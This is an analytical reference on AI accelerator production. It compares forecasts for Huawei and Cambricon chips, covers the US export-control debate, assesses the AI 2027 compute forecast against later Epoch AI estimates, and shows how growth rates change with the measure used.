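About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer. The bank Mizuho put the chip's yield at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). At that yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide 5.8 million good dies a year, enough for 2.9 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more than twice that wafer capacity by the end of 2025, though Huawei had to share it with other customers. They concluded that dies would soon stop being the main limit on production.

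Memory was scarcer. Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000.

Epoch AI, in a 2026 report on Huawei, estimated how much of this stock remained at the start of that year:

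1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It used about 7.6 million to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses of 20%.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

The result is sensitive to the share of HBM stacks that Huawei is assumed to have received. If it received 90%, it could make 410,000 more 910Cs instead of 280,000. Epoch AI also estimated that HBM smuggled into China in 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips, which raises its 2026 figure to 430,000. It calls the smuggling estimate "highly speculative".

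### What limits production in 2026 and 2027

The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly in how they treat memory. Patel and colleagues assumed that foreign HBM would run out and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million if it had enough memory.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip, using 1.6 million dies in total. Bloomberg attributed the shortage of Ascends partly to low yields and the difficulty of joining two dies in a package. If Huawei did make 700,000 chips in 2025, the plan would increase the number of dies by 60% but not the number of chips.

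In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed production totals instead of calculating them from supplies. McGuire identified China's chip factories as the main limit on production, because export controls deny them advanced equipment.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | | HBM |
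| Bloomberg, 2025 | 700,000 | | Yield and packaging |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 2 million | Chip factories |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4 million | Chip factories |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | | HBM |

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expected shipments. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. This stage needs less memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI believes that the 950PR uses ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM. The rest are 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, a version of the 950 with HBM.

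The 2025 forecast of up to 300,000 chips was far too low for Huawei's total but close for chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects domestic HBM to supply only about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

Evidence from 2026 suggests strong demand and several shortages. RTHK (2026) reported in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs that year, with full shipments starting only in the second half. Because the 950PR probably needs no HBM, its main limit is the supply of dies, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese factories could barely keep up. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei moved up the launch of a future training chip but admitted that supply could not meet demand.

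China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei's quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that by November Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM.

Huawei's revenue projection for 2026 suggests that fewer than 1.5 million chips will reach customers that year. At prices from the start of the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion. Huawei expected $12 billion, based on orders it had already received, so those two chips alone would account for all of the projected revenue. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so many of those made in 2026 may not ship until 2027. Without any 950DTs, shipments would be about 1.2 million.

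HBM limits Ascend production even more in 2027 if the foreign stockpile is gone. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027. HBM takes about five months to go from wafer to finished chip, so Ascends made in 2027 depend on wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If CXMT made almost no HBM before 2025 and expanded steadily, it would start about 3.6 times as many wafers for 2027's chips as for 2026's. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% to 70% in the model, which leaves enough memory for roughly 800,000 950DTs at the same yield. To reach even McGuire's median of 2 million chips, Huawei would need more than a million chips without HBM, or more foreign memory.

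### Converting Ascends to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's best estimates show why a count of Ascends understates Huawei's growth from 2024 to 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0.5× |
| 910C | 50,000 | 600,000 | 12× |
| Total chips | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.8× |
| H100-equivalents | 180,000 | 530,000 | 2.9× |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.7× |

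A 910B equals about 0.35 H100s and a 910C nearly 0.8, so the shift to the 910C raised the average H100 equivalent per chip. For 2025, Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000 chips, 15% more than Bernstein's 700,000. Their estimate includes a larger share of 910Cs, so the gap is over 40% in H100 equivalents, at about 560,000 versus 390,000.

These ratios come from uncertain specifications. Published speeds for the 910B vary by more than 40%, and Epoch AI had to assume that the 910C performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 910C may do worse in practice. According to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed 60% as well as an H100. Using that ratio for the 910C would lower the 2025 total to about 430,000.

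In 2026 the pattern reverses, because the 950 series has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an average of 0.59 per chip. Units grow by almost 90% from 2025, but computing power grows by only about two-thirds. Extending the 2025 trend in performance per chip would therefore overestimate Huawei's computing power in 2026.

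### Cambricon's published count

Unlike Huawei, Cambricon publishes its total sales, from which Epoch AI subtracted edge chips, the small processors for devices outside data centers. To estimate how many there were, it first worked backward from the reported growth rates to get the figures for 2024:

- Sales rose by 201.57% to 117,436 in 2025, so Cambricon sold about 38,943 chips in 2024.
- Production rose by 409.84% to 127,673, so the company made about 25,042 chips in 2024. Outside estimates put shipments of its data center chip, the Siyuan 590, at 25,000 to 26,000 that year.
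- The other 13,901 chips sold in 2024 must have been edge chips. Edge revenue was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan each.

Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that equals 7,204 edge chips, leaving 110,232 Siyuan 590s. The calculation assigns all of 2024's production to the 590, so the edge chips sold that year must have come from older stock. An error in the edge chip count would have little effect on the result. If edge chips cost half as much in 2025, the number of 590s would still be about 103,000.

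The 590 sold for an average of 58,760 yuan in 2025, up 26% from 2024, possibly because ByteDance had received a large discount as an early customer. Dividing 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have given an estimate of 139,000 chips. IDC's figure of about 116,000 is close to Cambricon's total sales, so it may include edge chips.

Cambricon shipped 110,000 data center chips, each with 0.26 times the computing power of an H100, for a total of about 29,000 H100-equivalents. It shipped 14% as many chips as Huawei but only about 5% as much computing power.

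Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) cited a plan by Cambricon to triple production in 2026, while Epoch AI cites a target of 500,000 chips, more than four times 2025 sales. The two reports are closer if only the 590 and its successor, the 690, are counted. Those were to make up at most 300,000 of the 500,000, or 2.7 times the number of 590s sold in 2025.

Growth rates for China as a whole also depend on which chips are included. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies 900,000 in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese makers. Measured against IDC's figure, the forecast would mean growth of 29%.

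### How the export-control debate uses the forecasts

High forecasts for Huawei supported the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. The president concluded that the sales posed a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials estimated that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. They also wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's in China.

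Making the estimated three million 910Cs would take 24 million HBM stacks, almost twice the foreign stockpile. SMIC might have been able to make the dies, but Huawei didn't have a source for that much memory. Epoch AI's later figure for 910Cs in 2026 is 430,000.

The case for exports doesn't depend entirely on that number, because supporters can also argue that restrictions push Chinese customers toward Huawei, giving the company the revenue and experience to improve. Chinese makers supplied 41% of the accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC, and ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Huawei's Eric Xu later said Ascends had overtaken Nvidia's chips there. The argument assumes that H200s would replace Ascends instead of adding to China's supply, and that Chinese companies would buy them. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who backed the policy, soon doubted the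 second assumption, saying "They're rejecting our chips" in Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

Supporters of export controls have used the low forecasts. In a July 2025 letter opposing H20 exports, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited Kessler's figure of 200,000 as evidence that Chinese companies couldn't match Nvidia's scale. In December, the committee disputed the estimate of a few million 910Cs, arguing that Huawei had depended on foreign dies and memory and might be unable to make the chip at scale without them.

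McGuire also tested the case for controls against higher forecasts. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would produce only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000 chips. McGuire called this double the highest public estimate, but the Wall Street Journal and Patel and colleagues had already published figures that high, and IDC later confirmed them. McGuire also mistook SemiAnalysis's 2026 forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 chips for a 2025 forecast. These mistakes don't overturn the conclusion, because the high case covers what Huawei shipped. Epoch AI likewise puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

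Some comparisons probably overstate the US lead. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that US companies would make at least 50 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2026, adjusted for performance. Epoch AI's figures put Nvidia's output at 26 times Huawei's. If Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world's new computing power, all US companies together would make about 40 times as much as Huawei. Counting Cambricon and other Chinese makers would lower the ratio further.

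The case for export controls assumes that China's total computing power matters more than Huawei's share of the Chinese market. It also assumes that the memory shortage will last, which depends on enforcement and on how quickly CXMT expands.

An analyst's estimate of Huawei's production doesn't determine their position on export controls. Patel and colleagues gave one of the highest counts for 2025 but supported strict controls, because they expected the memory shortage to cut production the next year. Kessler gave the lowest count but warned Congress against "a false sense of security".

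H200s had begun shipping to China by July 2026, as Kessler confirmed at a hearing covered by Legis1. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100, so about 880,000 of them would match Huawei's entire 2026 output. Since Huawei couldn't meet demand that September, H200s delivered in 2026 probably mostly added to China's computing power rather than replacing Ascends.

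## The AI 2027 forecast of chip production through 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It was published in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies build superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The scenario's rapid progress in AI has little effect on this part of the forecast, which depends mainly on how fast suppliers can expand.

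### How the forecast works

Dean multiplied two annual growth rates:

Growth in computing power = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

Dean rounded the result up to 2.25. Over the 2.75 years from March 2025 to December 2027, that rate multiplies the total by 9.3, close to the forecast's tenfold increase.

The 1.35 is a historical trend measured by Epoch AI. The 1.65 is based on growth in packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to limit production. Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC had announced packaging growth of 1.6× a year through 2026, and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both companies would do better and double their capacity every year. But newer chips need taller memory stacks and more complex packaging, which are harder to manufacture, so Dean divided the growth by 1.2 (2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67,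 rounded to 1.65).

Wafers were much less scarce. Dean estimated that TSMC's two most advanced processes produced 2.5 million wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million working chips the size of an H100. AI chips accounted for about 2 million of those, or 3%. (The forecast's main table lists 3 million for that year, which would be 4%.) Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of this capacity by 2027. After that, Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow production growth from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year.

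| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area produced, in H100-sized chips | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power produced, in H100-equivalents | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Total available at year-end, in H100-equivalents | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

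The third row is the product of the first two, with some rounding. The last row adds 2 million H100-equivalents from before 2023 and removes old chips, which Dean assumed would last about four years.

The figures for 2023 and 2024 were themselves estimates. For 2024, Dean started with purchases of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by Nvidia's ten largest buyers and assumed that these buyers accounted for 60% of Nvidia's sales, which gave an Nvidia total of 3 million. Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta and Microsoft added about 2 million.

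The scenario affects the production forecast only in 2027. On the historical trend, performance per unit of area would reach 2.2 that year. Dean raised it to 2.4 because AI companies in the scenario use AI to design specialized chips for running their models. The increase accounts for about 5 million of the 60 million H100-equivalents produced that year.

### Why the forecast counts silicon area

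Chip makers often improve a GPU by making it larger. A Blackwell package has about 2.5 times the computing speed of an H100 but contains twice as much compute silicon. Multiplying growth in wafer capacity by growth in speed per GPU would therefore count the extra silicon twice. Dean avoided this by measuring production in H100-sized pieces of silicon and performance per unit of area.

The Rubin GPU illustrates the adjustment. Dean expected it to perform six times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, with 2.4 times the die area. Performance per unit of area would therefore rise 2.5-fold (6 ÷ 2.4) in three years, or about 1.36× a year, which matches the historical trend.

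Dean reached the sixfold figure by assuming that Rubin would be 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell, with factors of 1.2 from larger dies, 1.7 from TSMC's newer manufacturing process and 1.1 from other improvements. These factors multiply to about 2.2, which Dean rounded up to 2.4.

Dean's estimate of Rubin's speed was still low by the 8-bit measure used elsewhere in this reference. It did not include the details that Nvidia announced in March 2025. Nvidia planned for Rubin to be 3.3 times as fast as a B300, or about 8 H100-equivalents. Dean's forecast of the timing was more accurate. Dean expected mass production in late 2026, and Nvidia shipped its first Rubin racks in August.

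### How close the 2025 forecast came

Epoch AI later estimated that the chip designers it tracks sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the total to about 20 million. Dean had forecast 11 million for the year and a total of 18 million.

The forecast was less accurate than the first comparison suggests, because "over 10 million" is a minimum. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total tripled during 2025. If it tripled to 20 million, chip makers added about 13 million that year, and Dean's production forecast was about 17% too low.

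| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or sold in 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Produced or sold in 2024 | 5 million | About 5 million |
| Produced or sold in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |

Only the last two rows test the forecast, since the first two compare estimates of past years. The 2023 estimates differ mostly because of chips from companies other than Nvidia. Dean put these at 0.8 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI counted about 0.2 million, all of them Google's.

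Dean's forecast of the total was only 10% too low, partly because it used a higher starting figure. Dean put the total at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million. With the lower starting figure and the same growth during the year, Dean would have forecast about 16 million for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million before the data covered all of 2025. Compared with that early figure, Dean's 18 million could have looked too high rather than too low.

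Several differences in definition also affect the score:

- *Sold or running.* Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take one or two quarters to install. If Dean's "available" compute means running chips, 18 million was too high.
- *Old chips.* Dean removed about 2 million H100-equivalents of old chips in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. Adding them back would raise Dean's total to 20 million.
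- *Missing makers.* The chips that Epoch AI leaves out, such as Meta's and Microsoft's, could raise its total by up to 2 million or so.
- *The unit of performance.* Dean defined an H100-equivalent by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This usually gives the same result as Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, but it counts a B300 as about 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5 because the chip is especially fast at 4-bit operations.

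The choice of unit makes the largest difference to 2025 production. Epoch AI used total processing performance in a study of chip prices, and its spending figures imply sales of almost 16 million H100-equivalents in 2025. By that measure, Dean's forecast was about 30% too low. The 8-bit comparison is probably fairer, because Dean compared Nvidia's generations by their 16-bit speed, which doesn't reflect the B300's extra 4-bit speed.

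### Why production beat the forecast

Nvidia's growth in 2025 came more from extra silicon than from better chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 4 million H100-sized dies in 2024 and 7.7 million in 2025, an increase of 1.9×. Computing power per die rose by 1.4×, partly because sales of the slower H20 fell. For the whole market, Dean had expected the number of dies to rise by 1.65× and computing power per die by 1.35×.

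Dean was right about packaging capacity in 2025. If TSMC expanded steadily between the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses, its average capacity slightly more than doubled, from about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 54,000 in 2025. The HBM market grew almost as fast, from $18 billion to $35 billion, although higher prices may account for some of that growth. Dean's reduction for harder manufacturing may therefore have been too large, at least for Nvidia.

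The forecast also identified the right limits, since packaging and HBM were far scarcer than advanced wafers in 2025.

### The forecast for 2026 so far

Dean expected chip makers to produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to 40 million. The available evidence suggests slightly more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, based on chips sold through mid-2026. Capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, so it should have reached about 31 million a year later. Subtracting the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 leaves 11 million for the first half of 2026. The inputs are rounded, so this figure could easily be off by 2 million.

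If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the second half of 2026 will add about 17 million (11 × √2.5), bringing sales for the year to about 28 million and the total to about 48 million.

Estimates for individual companies support a figure in this range. Nvidia's revenue implies sales of about 6.5 million Blackwells and Rubins in 2026, equivalent to at least 16 million H100s even if every chip were a Blackwell. The 3.1 million Google TPUs implied by Epoch AI's quarterly counts would add at least 6.5 million H100-equivalents. The two companies' chips would total almost 23 million H100-equivalents, before counting Rubin's higher speed or any chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

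Packaging capacity has grown more slowly in 2026 than Dean expected. Epoch AI's range for the end of the year implies average growth of about 58%, close to TSMC's original plan and well below a doubling. The forecast for 2026 is holding up mainly because production had already exceeded the forecast in 2025.

Spending also grew faster than Dean expected. He forecast $600 billion of AI data center spending in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Some of that money pays for buildings and equipment that companies will use later, so the higher spending doesn't show that computing power cost more than Dean expected.

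Dean's total of 100 million at the end of 2027 now looks achievable. With 48 million sold by the end of 2026, chip makers would need to sell another 52 million in 2027, only 1.9× the 28 million sold in 2026. If growth stays at 2.5×, the total sold would reach about 118 million, though only about 94 million would be running if installation takes a quarter.

Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) forecast a much lower total of 64.8 million, based on predictions from only three people. For the total to be that low, sales would have to fall to about 17 million in 2027.

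### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI had published a longer projection in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It based this range on several forecasts:

- TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year for five years. Epoch AI attributed part of this to higher prices, which left about 35% for growth in the number of GPUs.
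- AMD expected data center chip sales to grow by 70% a year, or about 60% in units.
- TSMC's packaging capacity had recently expanded by 30% to 100% a year.

Epoch AI also identified packaging and HBM as the main limits. It estimated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity in 2024. TSMC's most advanced wafer production would not be the first constraint even if it grew by only 5% to 20% a year.

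Epoch AI's median projection was 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. The number is similar to Dean's forecast for an earlier date, but it covers only the chips available for one company's largest training run. Epoch AI calculated that a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that 100 million would support a run of 9 × 10²⁹.

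The world total would be much larger. Epoch AI assumed that one developer would own 10% to 40% of the world's data center GPUs and use about 80% of its share for training. If the developer owned 20%, the median projection would imply:

100 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 625 million H100-equivalents worldwide

To reach the median projection from 20 million at the end of 2025, the total would have to double every year until the end of 2030. It has recently grown faster than that, so the projection could be met even if growth slowed considerably. Growth of 2.5× a year would give almost 2 billion, close to the 2.5 billion implied by the top of Epoch AI's range.

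So far, packaging capacity has grown at rates from the middle of the range to slightly above the top. Average capacity more than doubled in 2025 and should grow by about 58% in 2026. The 35% derived from TSMC's forecast was far too low for both years. Epoch AI also started from the press forecast of 1.5 million to 2 million H100s for 2024, which was too low.

The assumption about wafers may fail sooner. Epoch AI expected data center GPUs to use about 20% of the most advanced wafers produced through 2030. The four largest designers already used about 12% in 2025. If their use grows by 60% a year and wafer supply by 15%, their share will pass 20% in 2027. This supports Dean's view that wafers will become a more serious limit after 2027.

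### Why measured growth fell from 3.3× to 2.5×

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing power sold per quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, it estimated that growth since 2024 was about 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. Most of the difference comes from the starting date.

The earlier period includes 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sales surged after the release of ChatGPT, while a trend starting in 2024 leaves out that surge. Sales of computing power rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, or 5.9×, which Epoch AI rounds to 6×.

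The slower rate was already visible in the January data, without any figures from 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 925,000 H100-equivalents for the first quarter of 2024 and 3.89 million for the third quarter of 2025. That is 4.2× growth in a year and a half, or 2.6× a year, so 3.3× was too high a rate for the recent past.

The January trend also mixes real growth with a change in coverage. Epoch AI's data include only Nvidia and Google until the end of 2023, then add Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal and put the added companies at less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its table, they account for 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Total sales appear to rise by 73% from the previous quarter, while Nvidia's and Google's combined sales rose by only 30%.

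Epoch AI gave a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1× for the January rate, and the October rate falls below it. The interval reflects uncertainty in estimating a constant growth rate. It doesn't account for changes in growth over time, which are the larger risk in a forecast.

Growth over a longer period has been close to the recent rate. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by about 2.3× a year since 2019. This estimate covers the installed stock of one company's chips rather than quarterly sales by all companies, but the two should grow at similar rates over many years of steady growth. It suggests that 2023 was unusual and that 2.5× a year is closer to normal.

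### Extending the trend to 2028

The simplest forecast multiplies current sales by a constant growth rate:

Sales in a future year = current sales × (annual growth rate)^(number of years)

The table starts with 28 million H100-equivalents produced in 2026 and a total of 48 million by the end of that year. The last row assumes, as Dean expects, that wafers will slow production growth to 1.25× after 2027. With efficiency still rising by 1.35×, computing power would then grow by about 1.7×.

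| Annual growth | Sold in 2027 | Sold in 2028 | Total by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (January 2026 trend) | 92 million | 305 million | 445 million |
| 2.5× (October 2026 trend) | 70 million | 175 million | 293 million |
| 2.25× (Dean's rate) | 63 million | 142 million | 253 million |
| 2.25× in 2027, then 1.7× | 63 million | 106 million | 217 million |

The January trend gives 74% more sales in 2028 than the October trend. The gap would have been larger in a forecast starting from 2025, because the difference would have compounded for three years instead of two. Sales of 13 million in 2025 would reach 467 million in 2028 at 3.3× a year, compared with 203 million at 2.5×. The 3.3× rate would also have predicted sales of 43 million for 2026, about 50% more than now seems likely.

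Fubon's unit forecasts for 2028 can be used as a rough check. They add up to about 26 million Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Those chips would need to average almost 7 H100-equivalents each to provide 175 million in total, slightly less than the 8 planned for a Rubin, and almost 12 each to provide 305 million. Chips with four compute dies, such as Rubin Ultra, could exceed 12, but they would have to make up a large share of sales.

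### Whether growth will slow

Growth in computing power can also be calculated from the buyer's side:

Growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together these give growth of 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49), the same as the October trend. If performance per dollar rose at the older rate of 30% a year, growth would be 2.2× a year.

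| Growth in spending | Performance per dollar up 30% | Performance per dollar up 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 30% | 1.7× | 1.9× |
| None | 1.3× | 1.5× |

Continued growth at 2.5× therefore requires spending to keep rising quickly, which may be difficult. At $1 trillion a year, AI investment would already equal almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group would have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors to increase capital spending further.

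Performance per dollar may also improve more slowly. Epoch AI found that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell. The average of 49% therefore depends on how often new generations arrive. Higher memory costs and Nvidia's price increases could offset some of the gain from Rubin.

Another reason for a slowdown is the time needed to build new capacity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies once only had to rent some computing power to train a leading model, but now have to build large data centers and expand chip factories. Investors are also likely to increase spending in stages, checking whether each stage has paid off before funding the next. Each stage gets longer as projects take more time.

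Epoch AI found signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. Sales may also have been in a lull between chip generations, since the data end in July 2026, before Nvidia recorded any revenue from Rubin. Because Rubins are much faster than Blackwells, computing power can rise quickly even if the number of GPUs barely changes.

Epoch AI reported that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that demand exceeded supply. It estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. At the end of 2025, the two companies used only about 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute, so they could grow faster than the market by taking a larger share. Once they use most of the world's compute, they can keep growing at that pace only if total production speeds up.

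Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues more broadly that investment, chips and energy could all keep growing on their current trends until the end of the decade. It considers the most likely causes of a change to be a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of research and development. The last could speed up growth instead of slowing it.

For 2027, growth of 2× to 2.5× seems more likely than a sharp slowdown. Nvidia expects revenue to rise by about 75%, which would mean growth of 2.3× to 2.6× if performance per dollar improves by 30% to 49%. Nomura forecasts packaging capacity of about 2 million wafers in 2027, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure for 2026. The case for 2.5× growth in 2028 is weaker, because it would require another large increase in spending just as Dean expects wafers to become scarce and Nomura expects data center construction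 to slow server sales.

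## How growth between years depends on the measure

Nvidia shipped only about a sixth more AI GPUs in 2025 than in 2024, but the combined computing power of each year's shipments rose 2.7-fold. Both figures come from the same estimates of sales by GPU model. Measuring shipments in dies, memory, electricity or dollars gives other growth rates.

### One set of sales, seven measures

The table below starts from Epoch AI's counts of each Nvidia model. Those counts stop on October 26, 2025, so the 2025 column adds about 900,000 GPUs for the rest of the year, in line with Epoch AI's later figure for the fourth quarter. The 2025 column then contains 750,000 H100s and H200s, 550,000 H20s, 1.7 million B200s and 1.5 million B300s. The 2026 column is a projection of 5.9 million B300s and 600,000 Rubins, based on Nvidia's revenue and guidance.

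| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, projected | Growth, 2024–25 | Growth, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 3.8 million | 4.5 million | 6.5 million | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Compute dies | 4.0 million | 7.7 million | 13 million | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| H100-equivalents (8-bit) | 3.3 million | 8.8 million | 19.8 million | 2.7× | 2.2× |
| Memory capacity (petabytes) | 430 | 890 | 1,870 | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| Memory bandwidth (exabytes per second) | 16 | 31 | 60 | 1.9× | 2.0× |
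| Chip power (gigawatts) | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| Chip revenue | $95 billion | $153 billion | $290 billion | 1.6× | 1.9× |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8.0 for the B200. Because Nvidia doesn't disclose how many Hoppers were H200s, the table assumes half were in both years. If all the Hoppers had been H100s in 2024 and H200s in 2025, bandwidth would have grown 2.2× instead of 1.9×.

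Chip power is the maximum each chip can draw continuously, which is 700 watts for an H100 and, in a rack, 1,200 for a B200 and 1,400 for a B300. The figure of 2,000 watts for a Rubin is an assumption. Revenue is calculated from Epoch AI's central prices and an assumed price of $60,000 per Rubin.

The 2025 growth rates are probably somewhat low, because Epoch AI's model has too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells. Correcting both would raise growth in packages from 17% to about 38% and growth in computing power from 2.7× to 3.2×.

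Annual sales and the installed stock can also grow at very different rates. Nvidia sold about 5.9 million of these GPUs from 2022 to 2024. The 4.5 million it sold in 2025 increased that total by 76%, while annual shipments grew by 17%. Reporting the 76% as growth in shipments would overstate that growth more than fourfold.

### How much growth came from selling more chips

Growth in computing power is the product of two factors:

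Growth in compute = growth in units × growth in average performance per chip

For Nvidia in 2025, this was 1.17 × 2.27 = 2.66. Because the factors multiply, their contributions are easiest to compare with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Unit growth accounted for 16% of the total (ln 1.17 ÷ ln 2.66), and better chips for the other 84%.

| | Compute | Units | Performance per chip | Share of growth from units |
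|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024–25 | 2.7× | 1.17× | 2.27× | 16% |
| Nvidia, 2025–26, projected | 2.2× | 1.44× | 1.55× | 46% |
| Huawei, 2024–25 | 2.9× | 1.78× | 1.66× | 53% |
| Google's TPUs, second to third quarter of 2026 | 2.0× | 1.65× | 1.21× | 72% |

The Huawei row uses estimates by You and colleagues, and the TPU row uses estimates by Somala and You. The TPU row covers one quarter, so its growth factors can't be compared with the annual ones, but its split can.

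Performance per chip can rise because a package contains more compute dies or because each die is faster. In 2025 the number of compute dies in the average Nvidia package rose 1.63×, more than the 1.4× rise in computing power per die. Extra dies will add little until Rubin Ultra, because almost every package Nvidia sells in 2026 already has two dies.

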